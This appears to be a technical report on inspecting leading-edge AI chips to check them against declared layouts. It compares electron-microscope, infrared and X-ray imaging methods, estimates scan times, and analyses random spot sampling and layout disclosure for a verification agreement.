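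In a gate-all-around transistor, the current runs through a stack of thin silicon sheets. The prototypes that Karapetyan and colleagues imaged have three sheets in each stack. An electron microscope imaging the surface from above or below would show only the nearest one. This matters little for a layout comparison, because the factory's process normally sets the number of sheets and the designer draws only the outline of the stack. The move from FinFETs to gate-all-around transistors may therefore complicate the comparison less than the smaller dimensions or the metal that some new processes put on the back of the chip.

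On a "2 nm" chip, the tightest wires repeat about every 20 nm, so each wire and each gap is roughly 10 nm wide. An inspector needs a resolution of about 10 nm or better to follow every wire. The table compares the best published results with this standard.

| Method | Resolution on a chip | Fine enough for the tightest wires? | What happens to the chip | Needs an accelerator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
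| SEM after layer removal | A few nm, at the surface | Yes | Destroyed layer by layer | No |
| Electron ptychography | Finer than an atom | Yes, in a very thin slice | Slice cut out | No |
| Infrared, ordinary lens | About 750 nm | No | Survives | No |
| Infrared, solid immersion lens | 100 to 150 nm | No | Survives | No |
| X-ray ptychography, small pillar | 4 nm | Yes | Pillar cut out | Yes |
| X-ray ptychography, flat sample | 18.9 nm | No | Region stays in place | Yes |
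| Laboratory X-ray tomography at NIST | 75 to 80 nm | No | Thinned, some layers removed | No |

A method that fails this test can still be useful, since an inspector looking for a substituted product may only need to see blocks.

### Removing layers under an electron microscope

Electron microscopy is the most practical way to check individual cells at a leading-edge node, and most of the difficulty is in preparing the sample. Karadağ and colleagues describe the usual sequence. The laboratory first dissolves a plastic package with acid, or mills off the metal lid that covers several dies in an advanced package. It often then cuts through one die, destroying it, to see the material and thickness of every layer. It uses that information to choose whether to remove each layer of the next die with liquid chemicals, polishing, plasma or an ion beam.

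The surface has to stay flat throughout polishing. On a die 25 mm wide with a wiring layer 40 nm thick, a tilt of one part in 625,000 removes the whole layer at one edge before the other edge loses any. Over a patch 1 mm wide, the tilt would have to reach one part in 25,000 to do the same. Checking which product is on the die needs only such a patch, so it avoids much of the problem.

The operator usually checks the surface with a light microscope or an SEM to decide when to stop removing material. The right detector depends on the layer. Electrons that bounce back from the sample show metal clearly against the surrounding insulation, while electrons knocked out of the surface show the fine relief of transistor gates.

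There is some evidence that SEM images stay usable at small dimensions. Gehrmann and colleagues trained their software on images that included metal structures as small as about 20 nm, and chip factories inspect wafers from advanced nodes with electron beams every day. An outside laboratory, however, has to remove material to reach each layer, using equipment that Karadağ and colleagues say costs millions of dollars.

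For the finest details, laboratories combine the SEM with a focused ion beam, which shaves off one thin slice at a time while the microscope images each fresh surface. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the current choice for chip inspection at the highest resolution. The process destroys the region it examines, so nobody can repeat the measurement there.

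Electron ptychography goes further and shows single atoms. Karapetyan and colleagues cut a thin slice from a test structure made at the Belgian research centre imec, moved an electron beam across it, and recorded a diffraction pattern at each position. As the beam moves, atoms at different depths shift across the patterns at different rates, much as nearby trees pass a train window faster than distant hills. Software uses these shifts to work out depth from a single scan. An ordinary microscope of this type focuses on one depth at a time, and its depth resolution is

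d_z = 2λ / α²

With the wavelength of 1.97 picometres and the beam angle of 0.03 radians used earlier, d_z is 4.4 nm, almost the 5 nm thickness of the silicon channel. Ptychography can do better than this limit. In one transistor, it showed the channel intact at a depth of 13 nm, partly missing at 22 nm and distorted at 28 nm. A conventional method showed the same channel intact at all three depths.

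Such images show that public laboratories can resolve gate-all-around transistors, but a slice about 40 nm thick is of little use for checking a layout. Such a slice could help an inspector confirm which manufacturing process a factory used, although an ordinary cross-section would normally be enough to tell a FinFET from a gate-all-around transistor.

### Infrared light through the back of the chip

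Silicon blocks visible light but is transparent to near-infrared light, so a near-infrared camera can image the circuit through the back of a die without removing a layer. The longer wavelength makes the image coarser. *Rapid Mapping of Digital Integrated Circuit Logic Gates via Multi-Spectral Backside Imaging* (Adato, Uyar and colleagues, 2016) estimates a resolution of about 750 nm for a good ordinary lens at a wavelength of 1 micrometre. A solid immersion lens, a silicon dome placed against the back of the chip, improves this to between 100 and 150 nm but captures a much smaller area at once. The narrowest wires in the 45 nm library used in the study are 65 nm wide, so even the better lens could not separate them.

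Adato and colleagues propose to identify gates by how they reflect light of different colours. The wires inside a gate behave like tiny antennas, and a wire of length L responds most strongly at a wavelength of roughly

λ = 2 × n × L

where n describes how much the surrounding material slows the light and is about 3 next to silicon. A wire 250 nm long would respond at about 1.5 micrometres. Because each type of gate has its own arrangement of wires, it also has its own pattern of reflections, and the microscope can measure this even if the whole gate fills only one pixel.

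In a simulation, software identified gates with almost 90% accuracy from five measurements at different wavelengths and polarisations. However, it had to distinguish only six types of gate, and a real library has hundreds of cell types. An error rate of 10% would also produce 100,000 false alarms on a chip with a million cells, which is too many for the method to be used to find altered cells. It might still identify a substituted product, because the right layout would match far better than the wrong one.

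Smaller gates are harder to tell apart by their reflected light. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a gate with four transistors takes up about 0.04 square micrometres. A spot of light 750 nm wide would cover about eleven such gates and mix their reflections. Software could perhaps compare the mixture with a prediction from the declared layout, but Adato and colleagues did not test this.

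The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang developed a much cheaper infrared method called IRIS, which needs only a light source and a slightly modified digital camera. Huang (2023) uses it to check a chip's medium and large features and relies on the chip's built-in self-tests for the small ones. The camera would reveal any extra circuit large enough to fake the results of those tests. In an inspection, however, the inspected party would supply the self-tests, so only the camera image would be independent evidence.

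That image could still let an inspector count processor cores and memory blocks. According to bunniestudios' *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang's own account of the method, it works on chips already mounted in a finished product and shows features of about a micrometre. In a later bunniestudios post, Huang uses it to put an upper limit on how much memory a chip contains, because even the smallest memory blocks are far larger than the smallest feature the method can show. A square AI core of 14 mm² would be about 3.7 mm wide, thousands of times wider than that feature.

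Infrared inspection does not work on every chip. Huang's slides from 38C3, a hacker conference in Germany, list the conditions. The back of the die has to be exposed and ideally polished, which excludes chips in plastic packages. The silicon must also contain few impurities, as it does at TSMC and similar factories. According to the slides, silicon with more impurities scatters too much light. They list Intel as a company that uses such silicon, along with Huawei's supplier SMIC, which is marked with a question mark. Someone would need to find out whether SMIC uses it before an agreement relied on infrared inspection. Power wiring on the back of a chip would probably block the view altogether.

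### X-ray ptychography at a synchrotron

X-rays have wavelengths far shorter than the features on a chip and pass through all its layers, so they can in principle show the complete wiring in three dimensions. The best results come from synchrotrons, ring-shaped particle accelerators in which fast electrons give off intense X-rays. Ptychography builds the image in four steps:

1. The beam passes through a small spot on the sample, and a detector behind it records a diffraction pattern. The detector measures how bright the X-rays are but not their phase, which describes how much the sample delayed them.
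2. The stage moves the sample by less than the width of the beam, so that the next spot overlaps the last.
3. Software searches for a single image that would produce all the recorded patterns. Because each part of the sample appears in several patterns, the overlaps provide enough information to recover the missing phase.
4. The stage turns the sample and the scan starts again. Software then combines the views from all angles into a three-dimensional image, as in a medical CT scan.

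In the *BeST* (2026) experiment, researchers at the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg scanned a commercial 40 nm microcontroller with a beam about 95 by 136 nm wide. They recorded 2,116 diffraction patterns, one at each position in a 46 by 46 grid.

The Paul Scherrer Institute set the 4 nm resolution record by imaging a chip made at the 7 nm node. The same group had reached 15 nm in 2017 and then made almost no progress for several years. The researchers then noticed that shorter exposures gave sharper patterns, which meant that the X-ray beam was wobbling. They began taking many very short exposures at each position. Software grouped these exposures by where the beam had been and added up each group to produce bright, sharp patterns.

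Finer resolution also leaves less of the sample's depth in focus. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, note that the depth of field shrinks with the square of the resolution, so going from 15 nm to 4 nm cuts it by a factor of about 14. A new reconstruction method that accounts for how the X-rays spread inside the sample recovered at least a factor of ten.

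The 4 nm result was only partly non-destructive, although people often describe this imaging that way. The X-rays left the sample intact, but the researchers had first used an ion beam to cut it out of the chip as a pillar less than 5 micrometres wide. Data collection took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). Such an image would give an inspector an extremely detailed view of a region that might hold a hundred or so logic gates. That is enough to show whether a factory can make a certain kind of transistor, and perhaps whether a few cells match the design file.

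The researchers needed a pillar because tomography works best when X-rays can cross the sample from every direction. In a flat chip, the X-rays' path gets much longer at shallow angles. With the beam 80 degrees from vertical, the X-rays cross almost six times the chip's thickness, and few reach the detector.

### Keeping the chip flat

Laminography avoids this problem by tilting the chip's rotation axis. Kang, Jiang and colleagues set the axis at 61 degrees to the beam (*Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits*, 2023). If the chip lies flat on the turning stage, the X-rays cross about twice its thickness (1 / cos 61°) in every view. The laboratory can image the region in place, without cutting out a pillar.

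The Paul Scherrer Institute had earlier used this method to image a 16 nm FinFET chip at a resolution of 18.9 nm. That resolution would not reliably separate the tightest wires on a "2 nm" chip, but it should show the coarser layers above them.

Laminography has an important advantage over photographing the transistor layer because, with high enough resolution, it would also reveal rerouted wires. But it can't detect a Trojan in a part of the chip that nobody has scanned, and X-rays would probably miss a change in doping because it adds so few atoms. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) therefore overstates the method when it claims in its headline that no hardware Trojan can hide from laminography.

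Tilting the axis also blurs the image in depth, because the X-rays never cross the chip from certain directions. The blur makes it harder to tell one layer from the next. Kang and colleagues used a neural network to fill in the missing information and to reduce the number of views needed. A full scan of an area of 26 by 38 micrometres, with views from 2,000 angles, took 11.1 hours. The network produced a similar image from 125 angles, which they estimate would take 0.7 hours to scan.

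An inspector should treat such shortcuts with care because the network tends to produce smooth, plausible shapes and might smooth away an unusual alteration. It was not trained on other chips, so it could not fill the gaps by copying a familiar circuit. Kang and colleagues checked the result against their own full scan instead of the design file, and left out layers that were ambiguous in that scan. For an inspection, someone would need to put small, known changes on a chip and check whether they appear in the reconstruction.

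Reconstructing an image can take longer than scanning the chip. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* describes a scan of a 16 nm chip at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The synchrotron scanned an area of 25 by 93 micrometres in 12.5 hours, but the first step of the reconstruction took 362 hours on eight graphics processors.

This has since become much faster. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026), researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory reconstructed 200 ptychographic images per second. In a separate trial at Argonne, an AI agent used incoming X-ray images to steer the microscope to the boundary between two regions of a chip. An inspector could use such an agent to find a particular block and scan only that block at high resolution. Argonne has tried the agent on only one chip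 and has not compared it with a human operator.

Scanning a whole die is still not feasible. Aidukas and colleagues, who set the 4 nm record, say that X-ray methods are too slow for large-scale microchip inspection. They plan to save time by exploiting the fact that chips consist of flat layers with mostly straight lines.

### Waiting for the upgraded Swiss source

Much of the hope for faster scans comes from the completed major upgrade of the Swiss Light Source, the synchrotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute. Physics Today reported in 2024 that the brighter beam could in theory shorten the 40-hour scan to about an hour, although the sample would still be only a few micrometres wide.

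The one-hour scan is still a forecast, because no chip image from the upgraded source seems to have appeared as of early December 2026. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026), the summary of a January talk, describes new optics and a fast shutter built to withstand the stronger beam, but still gives the 2024 image as the example of 4 nm resolution. According to an undated Paul Scherrer Institute page about the beamline used for these scans, staff had to postpone installing the mirrors and could not yet measure the beamline's performance.

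Access could be as much of a problem as speed. Researchers must submit a proposal to use the Swiss beamline, and a committee recommends who gets time. An inspectorate would need guaranteed time at a synchrotron that both sides accept and a secure way to bring confidential chips there. SEMs are much easier to place in a laboratory that both sides control.

### X-ray tomography in an ordinary laboratory

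The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has built an X-ray instrument from a modified scanning electron microscope with an X-ray detector. It does not need an accelerator ring. Nakamura and colleagues give the size of an earlier version as 1.65 by 1.30 metres, small enough for most laboratories.

The electron beam does not form the image directly. Fonseca and colleagues coated the back of a thinned chip with 100 nm of platinum and focused the beam on a spot less than 100 nm wide. The platinum gives off X-rays at that spot, and these spread out in a cone through the circuit to a detector on the other side. Because the spot lies so close to the circuit, the shadow on the detector is enormously enlarged:

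M = distance from spot to detector / distance from spot to circuit

The detector is 256 mm from the X-ray source and the circuit is 10.26 micrometres from it, which gives a magnification of about 25,000. A detector pixel 75 micrometres wide therefore corresponds to 3 nm on the chip. The actual resolution is much coarser, mainly because the X-rays come from a spot rather than a single point.

Fonseca and colleagues imaged a piece of a 130 nm-node chip containing wires 160 nm wide. They tilted the sample to seven angles between −22.5 and 22.5 degrees. Because the cone of X-rays is more than 30 degrees wide, the views together covered 78.5 degrees. The missing angles make the resolution in depth about 1.6 times worse than across the chip. Collecting the data took just over 10 hours, compared with at least 210 hours for the same region with the earlier detector. The researchers found that less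 than two hours' worth of data would have given a comparable image.

The researchers measured the resolution by splitting the data into two halves and reconstructing the circuit separately from each. The two images agreed closely on large features but less on smaller ones, where random noise dominated. Agreement fell below one half at 77 nm. Another test, based on how sharply the edge of a wire appears, gave 82 nm. The researchers also had the chip's design file, so they could compare the images with a known layout.

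Earlier laboratory instruments had coarser resolution. Fonseca and colleagues give 300 nm to 1 micrometre for commercial X-ray tools, and 100 to 150 nm for similar SEM-based instruments, which need more destructive preparation. The NIST team expects its next experiment to improve the resolution by another factor of two, to about 40 nm. That would still be about four times too coarse for the tightest wires on a leading-edge chip. But an instrument like this could probably show some of the coarser upper wiring layers, where two different products should also differ.

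The NIST instrument also damages the chip less than most of its competitors. According to Nakamura and colleagues, most laboratory instruments of this kind require the operator to choose a region a few micrometres wide and destroy everything around it. NIST keeps the sample flat, and Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) report in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* that they did not have to remove the region from the larger circuit. An inspector who found something suspicious could therefore examine the area next to it. But the laboratory had thinned the silicon to 8.6 micrometres and left only six circuit layers, so an inspector could not examine a chip this way and return it in working order.

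### Government-funded work

Several of these instruments exist because governments wanted to check chips made elsewhere. Szypryt, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) developed the NIST instrument with Sandia National Laboratories, and in *A tabletop x-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* they list verifying externally fabricated components among its uses. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, supported the work through its Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics (RAVEN) program.

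At that time, the team was trying to speed up imaging with a larger array of superconducting sensors. These sensors measure the energy of each X-ray, so they can distinguish X-rays produced in the platinum from those produced elsewhere in the sample. The team planned to use 3,000 sensors and had 818 working. The faster scan in 2026 instead used a commercial detector with more than four million pixels. The CHIPS Metrology Program, part of the US effort to support domestic chip manufacturing, funded the 2026 work, so the same instrument now serves factories looking for defects.

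This account of government programs covers only results that public laboratories such as NIST and Sandia have published, and leaves out most of the work under RAVEN. Government laboratories may be able to image finer structures or larger areas than published results show. But in an agreement between rival states, the inspected party would have little reason to accept an accusation based on an instrument its own experts could not examine.

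## How long does a whole chip take, and what does checking part of it show?

Photographing a large AI chip in full detail would take an ordinary electron microscope months or years per layer. Multi-beam microscopes could cut this to days. An inspector can often avoid the full scan, because a few hundred small images from random places on the die take about an hour and would very probably reveal a different product or a large changed block, though they would almost never reveal a single altered cell.

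### Counting pixels

An SEM measures one point at a time, so the scan time depends mainly on how many points there are:

T = (A / p²) × t × L / B

A is the die area, p the pixel width, t the dwell time (how long the beam rests on each pixel), L the number of layers, and B the number of beams. The whole-die times below are all calculated, not measured, for an 800 mm² die.

If each pixel is 2 nm wide, the tightest wires on a "2 nm" chip are about five pixels across. The die then has 8 × 10¹⁴ nm² / 4 nm², or 2 × 10¹⁴ pixels. At 100 nanoseconds per pixel, one beam would take 20 million seconds, or about 230 days, to image one layer. With 91 beams working perfectly in parallel, it would take 2.5 days.

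| Pixel width | One beam, 100 ns per pixel | One beam, 1 µs per pixel | 91 ideal beams, 100 ns per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 230 days | 6.3 years | 2.5 days |
| 5 nm | 37 days | 1 year | 10 hours |
| 10 nm | 9 days | 3 months | 2.4 hours |
| 100 nm | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 1.5 minutes |

Pixel width affects the total time most because the formula squares it. An inspector who can accept pixels five times as wide finishes in 1/25 of the time.

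A dwell time of 100 nanoseconds is optimistic for an ordinary microscope. *Trojan Scanner* (Asadi, 2021) lists scan times for a chip 1.5 mm square at dwell times from 1 to 100 microseconds. They range from one second to almost 31 days, depending on the settings. The one-second scan has pixels about 3 micrometres wide, far too coarse to show a gate, while the slowest has pixels about 10 nm wide. A short dwell time also makes the image noisier. According to Karadağ and colleagues, the best settings differ between instruments even for the same layer of the same chip, so a laboratory cannot simply copy another's scan time.

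Scanning every layer multiplies the time by the number of layers. According to Levi and Aeppli, a modern processor has more than 15 layers of wiring, so with the transistor layer there are at least 16. Scanning 16 layers with 2 nm pixels would take one beam about ten years, or 91 ideal beams about 41 days. The upper layers have much larger features, and if 10 nm pixels were enough for eight of the 16, the total time would fall by almost half.

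### What real scans suggest

Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph 0.962 mm² of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, one layer of an 800 mm² die would take about 3.4 years, more than five times the 230 days from the formula. The rates for their other chips give 1.1 years (65 nm), 1.5 years (90 nm) and 4.6 years (40 nm).

The formula leaves out the overlap between neighbouring tiles, which at 10% makes the microscope photograph about 23% more area than the die contains. It also leaves out the time the stage takes to move and settle between tiles, and any time the operator spends refocusing. Asadi's table gives some indication of how long such delays are. An image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels at 10 microseconds per pixel should take 42 seconds, but the table lists 85. At 3.2 microseconds per pixel, the formula's result is close to the listed time.

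A rougher estimate comes from the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, where an analyst recalls a factory manager saying that an electron-beam scan of a 1 cm² die could take close to a week. At that rate, an 800 mm² die would take about eight weeks. The estimate is second-hand and gives no pixel size, but it would be consistent with scanning pixels about 4 nm wide for 100 nanoseconds each.

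None of these times includes preparing the sample. A laboratory could shorten the scan by buying more microscopes and giving each one a piece of the die, or a different die made with the same masks. At the speed of the 28 nm test, ten microscopes would finish a layer in about four months.

### Many beams in one microscope

Making a single beam stronger reduces the time each pixel needs, but electrons repel each other, so a beam that carries too many spreads out and the image loses detail. A multi-beam microscope avoids this by scanning many weak beams over the sample at the same time. A separate detector collects the electrons from each beam, and software joins the small images into a large one.

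ZEISS, the German optics company, sells a 91-beam microscope that it says covers 1 cm² in around three hours with pixels 3.5 nm wide. At that rate, an 800 mm² layer would take about 24 hours, close to the ideal of 20 hours that the formula gives for 91 beams at 100 nanoseconds per pixel. With 2 nm pixels and the same pixel rate, a layer would take about three days.

In *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope*, Nickell and Zeidler (2019), both ZEISS employees, report using a larger version to image part of a graphics processor after removing its upper layers. The image had 1.7 billion pixels, each 5 nm wide, and took 0.6 seconds. An 800 mm² die would need about 19,000 such images, or about three hours of scanning alone. If moving and refocusing took one second per image, that would add more than five hours, so using more beams would save less and less time.

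Wafer inspection tools fall further short of the ideal. ASML (2022) announced a 25-beam system for chip factories and claimed up to 15 times the throughput of single-beam tools, which is 60% of the ideal 25 times. At the same efficiency, 91 beams would need about four days instead of 2.5 for a layer at 2 nm.

These are all suppliers' figures, and there is less evidence of how well the microscopes work on chips that a laboratory has taken apart. *Speeding up Chip Layer Imaging with a Multi-Beam SEM*, a conference talk from 2019, reports success in preliminary tests of processing such images for reverse engineering. A tilted or unevenly polished die could put some of the beams out of focus, because one field of view on the 331-beam instrument is 252 micrometres wide. The wiring layers may also have less contrast than in an ordinary SEM, because ZEISS's microscope detects electrons knocked out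 of the surface, not the ones that bounce back.

The amount of data is also a problem. At one byte per pixel, a layer imaged at 2 nm fills 200 terabytes, and 16 layers fill more than three petabytes. The laboratory would probably want to compare each tile with the layout as it arrives and keep only a compressed copy, but both sides might insist on keeping the original images in case of a dispute.

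An inspector has more time than a factory. According to Semiconductor Engineering, leading factories can hold a wafer for a little less than two hours between production steps, so they normally inspect only small parts of it with electron beams. A treaty laboratory that spent six weeks inspecting a die would probably still be fast enough to detect that a production line had switched products.

### Letting the design file steer the beam

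A normal SEM scans row by row and spends as much time on empty insulation as on a via. Chip factories have a faster alternative called vector scanning, in which software reads the design file and sends the beam directly to selected structures. The American company PDF Solutions uses it to target individual vias and contacts. If the structures of interest and a small margin around them filled 5% of a layer, scanning only that area could be up to 20 times faster, though the time the beam takes to move between structures and settle would reduce the speedup.

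The inspected party wrote the file used to steer the beam. A beam that visits only declared vias can show whether those vias exist, but it will miss any undeclared ones. The inspector would therefore also have to scan places where the file declares nothing, especially the filler cells.

Vector scanning seems more useful as a second pass. The laboratory could first scan the whole area quickly, then return to the few places where two similar cells differ and hold the beam there ten times as long. This would cut random noise at those places by a factor of about three and add very little scanning time. The laboratory must make this second pass before it removes the layer.

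### X-rays take far longer

X-ray ptychography images all the layers together, but it has to measure a volume instead of a surface. The Swiss team that set the 4 nm record collected 14,000 resolution elements per second. A resolution element here appears to be a cube as wide as the resolution. *Coherent imaging at the diffraction limit* describes an 8.5-hour scan of a 10 by 10 micrometre field at 22 nm resolution and gives a rate of around 3,000 elements per second. Counting cubes of that width gives the same rate if the sample was also about 10 micrometres deep.

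At 4 nm resolution, each element has a volume of 64 nm³, so the Swiss instrument covered 896,000 nm³ per second. In 40 hours it would cover a cube about 5 micrometres wide, which is consistent with the size of the scanned pillar. If the wiring and transistors of an 800 mm² die are together 5 micrometres deep, scanning the whole die would take about 140,000 years. The fortyfold speed-up hoped for from the synchrotron upgrade would reduce that to about 3,500 years.

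Coarser scans are faster but still far too slow for a whole die. *Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) gives two scan times for laminography, the method that keeps the chip flat. The table shows these times and that of the record scan, all scaled to 800 mm².

| Published scan | Resolution | Time | Scaled to 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 300 µm wide | 500 nm | 30 hours | 30 years |
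| Circle 40 µm wide | 19 nm | 60 hours | 4,400 years |
| Pillar under 5 µm wide | 4 nm | 40 hours | 140,000 years |

Levi and Aeppli, who worked on the same project, wrote in 2022 that mapping the entire wiring of an advanced processor took "more than a day". This is hard to reconcile with the times in the table. In the same article, they call a full scan at the highest resolution impractical and recommend zooming in on an area of interest.

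Holler and colleagues estimate that better synchrotrons and optics could together increase the usable X-rays 10,000-fold, which would allow faster or more detailed scans. Improving the resolution from 19 nm to 2 nm in the same scan time would require the whole increase, because the required exposure grows roughly with the fourth power of the resolution. If the laboratory instead used the increase for speed, Levi and Aeppli expect it to survey 1 cm² at 250 nm resolution in under 30 hours, or 800 mm² in about ten days. A scan at that resolution would be enough to check the floor plan without destroying the chip, but not to identify gates.

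Faster scanning hardware also shortens the scan. In *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022) kept the sample moving during the exposure instead of stopping at each point, and covered up to 273 square micrometres per second in two dimensions. At that speed, one view of an 800 mm² die would take 34 days. A three-dimensional image needs views from many angles, and taking 720 of them, as in the 22 nm scan, would take about 67 years.

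Small X-ray scans could still be useful for checking selected spots. Holler and colleagues replaced part of the lowest wiring layer in a 16 nm FinFET chip's design file with a fake pattern, and their software found the mismatch with the X-ray image. The software could also detect missing wiring. This was a demonstration rather than a blind test, since they planted the errors themselves, and they give no false positive rate.

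### What random spots can find

Instead of scanning the whole die, an inspector can photograph a number of small spots at random positions. Suppose a changed block covers a share a of the die. One random spot misses it with probability 1 − a, and n independent spots all miss it with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. The chance that at least one spot lands in the block is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If the block covers 1% of the die, checking 300 spots finds it about 95% of the time. This assumes that the comparison recognises the change whenever a spot lands on it. If only half of those spots looked clearly different, the inspector would need to check about 600.

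| Share of the die that differs | Area on an 800 mm² die | Spots needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 mm² | 5 |
| 10% | 80 mm² | 29 |
| 3% | 24 mm² | 99 |
| 1% | 8 mm² | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 mm² | 2,995 |

The first row is a cautious estimate for a substituted product because it allows half the die to match. The third row corresponds to the share of the original Ascend 910 that one AI core occupies.

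Each spot should be large enough to hold many cells. A square 10 micrometres wide would contain about 150 average cells on the 28 nm chip. Photographing 300 such spots at the speed of the 28 nm test would take just over an hour, plus the time to move between them. The laboratory would also have to expose the layer at every spot, so preparation would take much longer than imaging.

At the 28 nm error rate of about one in 4,100, the inspector should expect about eleven false alarms among the 45,000 cells in the images. These would normally fall in different spots. In a substituted block, dozens of the 150 cells in a spot should fail to match the file, so the inspector could ignore single flags and count a spot as a mismatch only if many of its cells are flagged.

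The laboratory loses little by ignoring single flags, because the spots are very unlikely to include a single altered cell anyway. The 300 spots cover 0.03 mm², or 0.004% of the die, so the chance that a particular cell is in one of them is about one in 27,000. For a 95% chance of photographing that cell, the laboratory would have to scan 95% of the die. If ten scattered cells were altered, it would still have to scan about 26% of the die for a 95% chance of photographing at least one.

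If all 300 spots match, the inspector can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the photographed layer differs from the file. The result gives no information about the other layers, however many spots the inspector checks on this one.

The spots could also be spread across several dies. Thirty spots on each of ten dies would give the same 95% chance as 300 on one, if the factory made all ten with the same masks. If only some of the dies had the change, the chance would be lower.

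### Random positions or a grid?

A regular grid can need fewer spots than random sampling if the changed block is compact. A square block covering 1% of an 800 mm² die is about 2.8 mm wide. If the grid points are spaced slightly less than that width apart and the block lines up with the grid, at least one point must land inside it. This takes about 100 spots, compared with 300 random ones.

However, a party that knows about the grid can choose a different shape. A strip 0.28 mm wide that runs the length of the die has the same area. If it runs parallel to the grid, a row of points has only about a 10% chance of landing on it, even if the inspector shifts the grid at random. With 100 purely random spots, the chance of hitting the strip would be 63%.

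A good compromise is to divide the die into equal squares and check one random position in each. Whatever the block's shape, this is at least as likely to land on it as the same number of purely random spots. The chance of missing the block is greatest when it fills an equal share of every square. That chance is then (1 − a)ⁿ, the same as for random spots, where a is the block's share of the die area and n is the number of spots.

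### Choosing the spots after registration

The formula holds only if the inspected party cannot predict which spots will be checked. Suppose a factory makes AI processors but registers the layout of a networking chip. If it knew all 300 spots in advance, it could copy the AI processor's real shapes into the file at those spots. This would change only 0.004% of the file, and every photograph would match. An expert reading the whole file might notice 300 patches of circuitry that look out of place, but an inspector who sees only the selected spots would not.

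The order of events therefore matters:

1. The party registers the complete layout in a form that it cannot change later.
2. The inspector chooses a die and takes custody of it.
3. The two sides draw the positions at random. For example, each side could seal a secret number, and the sum of the two could determine the positions once both sides have opened them.
4. The laboratory photographs those positions and compares them with the registered file.

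If the party learned the spots between the first two steps, it could no longer change the file, but it might try to supply a specially made die. That would be expensive, because the die would need its own masks, but a government might think it worthwhile. Keeping the spots secret until the die is in custody avoids this risk at no extra cost.

If dirt or a scratch hides a chosen position, the laboratory should photograph the same position on another die. If the inspector picked a new position instead, the party could steer the check away from an altered block by dirtying or scratching that block.

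### A coarse scan first

Choosing spots at random gives every square millimetre equal weight, although some blocks matter much more than others. A quick scan of the whole die can show where the blocks are before the laboratory chooses where to look closely. According to *Analytical Cost Metrics* (2018), which uses die photographs to estimate the area of processor components, marking out functional blocks is relatively easy compared with identifying gates. With pixels 100 nm wide, the scan would take 22 hours for an 800 mm² layer, even if the beam rested on each pixel for a full microsecond.

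The inspector would first compare the outlines of processor cores, memory and chip-to-chip links with the declared floor plan. A large undeclared block should show up at this stage. If the outlines match, the laboratory can then image a separate random sample of spots from each kind of block at high resolution.

This helps most with small blocks. Suppose the links take up 2% of the die and the factory has changed a quarter of their area, which is 0.5% of the die. Checking 300 random spots across the whole die would hit the changed part 78% of the time, while checking just 30 random spots inside the links would hit it more than 99.9% of the time. The inspector should take the boundaries from the coarse image as well as the file, since a party could declare a link block to be smaller than it is.

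*EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar two-step scan for finding hardware Trojans. The first scan is just sharp enough to locate the structures of interest, and the second images only those structures in detail. The team's goal, not a measured result, was to cover a 22 nm chip measuring 4 mm by 4 mm in less than a day. That would be about 25 times as fast as the 28 nm test. At that speed, an 800 mm² layer would take up to 50 days.

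Repeated blocks, such as the 32 AI cores of the original Ascend 910, can also reduce scanning time. The layout file should show whether the cores share one design. If they do, the laboratory could scan one randomly chosen core completely and check the others with a coarse image and a few spots each. At 2 nm per pixel and 100 nanoseconds per pixel, one beam would take about four days per layer to scan a core of 14 mm². The inspector would then know, almost cell by cell, whether that core matched its declared layout on that layer, but a small change in any of the other 31 could still go unnoticed.

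## How much of the layout must the inspector hold?

An inspector can check the cells on a die using a file that lists only each cell's position and which cells share a type. A party can also register a short cryptographic fingerprint of its layout and later hand over only the pieces the inspector picks. But withholding the full layout does little to protect the design if the inspector photographs the whole die, because the photographs show much of it.

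The table lists the main options, from most to least disclosure.

| What the inspector holds | What the inspector can check | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Full file | Cells, wiring and, with expert help, function | The whole design |
| Cell positions, type labels and first metal layer | Cells and the lowest wiring | Floor plan, cell counts and some short connections |
| Selected regions of the file | Those regions | The design of those regions |
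| Golden chip, no file | Whether later chips match it | Nothing until someone opens the chip |
| Cryptographic commitment | Whether the party later changes the file | Nothing until the party opens part of it |

An inspector with the full file can compare wires as well as cells, and experts can use it to work out what the circuit does. A rival with the same file could have masks made from it, so parties will probably resist this option most.

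### The reduced file in the 2023 test

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of 40 altered cells using much less than the full layout file. The script in their talk opens a file whose name indicates that it contains only standard cells and M1, the first metal layer, and the script doesn't read the metal.

Puschner and colleagues published files with cell outlines and anonymous labels for the standard cell area only, so anything outside it, such as a large memory block, is missing. emsec's settings reproduce the published results from these files, so the search did not depend on anything the researchers had removed.

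The inspector needs so little of the layout because the templates came from the chip's own images, which means the software needs no drawings of the cells. To use the first metal layer as well, the laboratory would need a second set of images, taken from the front of the chip.

### What the reduced file still gives away

Even without wiring, the file shows how many cells of each type the design has and how tightly they are packed. If the designer placed the same finished block several times, such as a processor core, its pattern of cells repeats, so a reader could count the copies.

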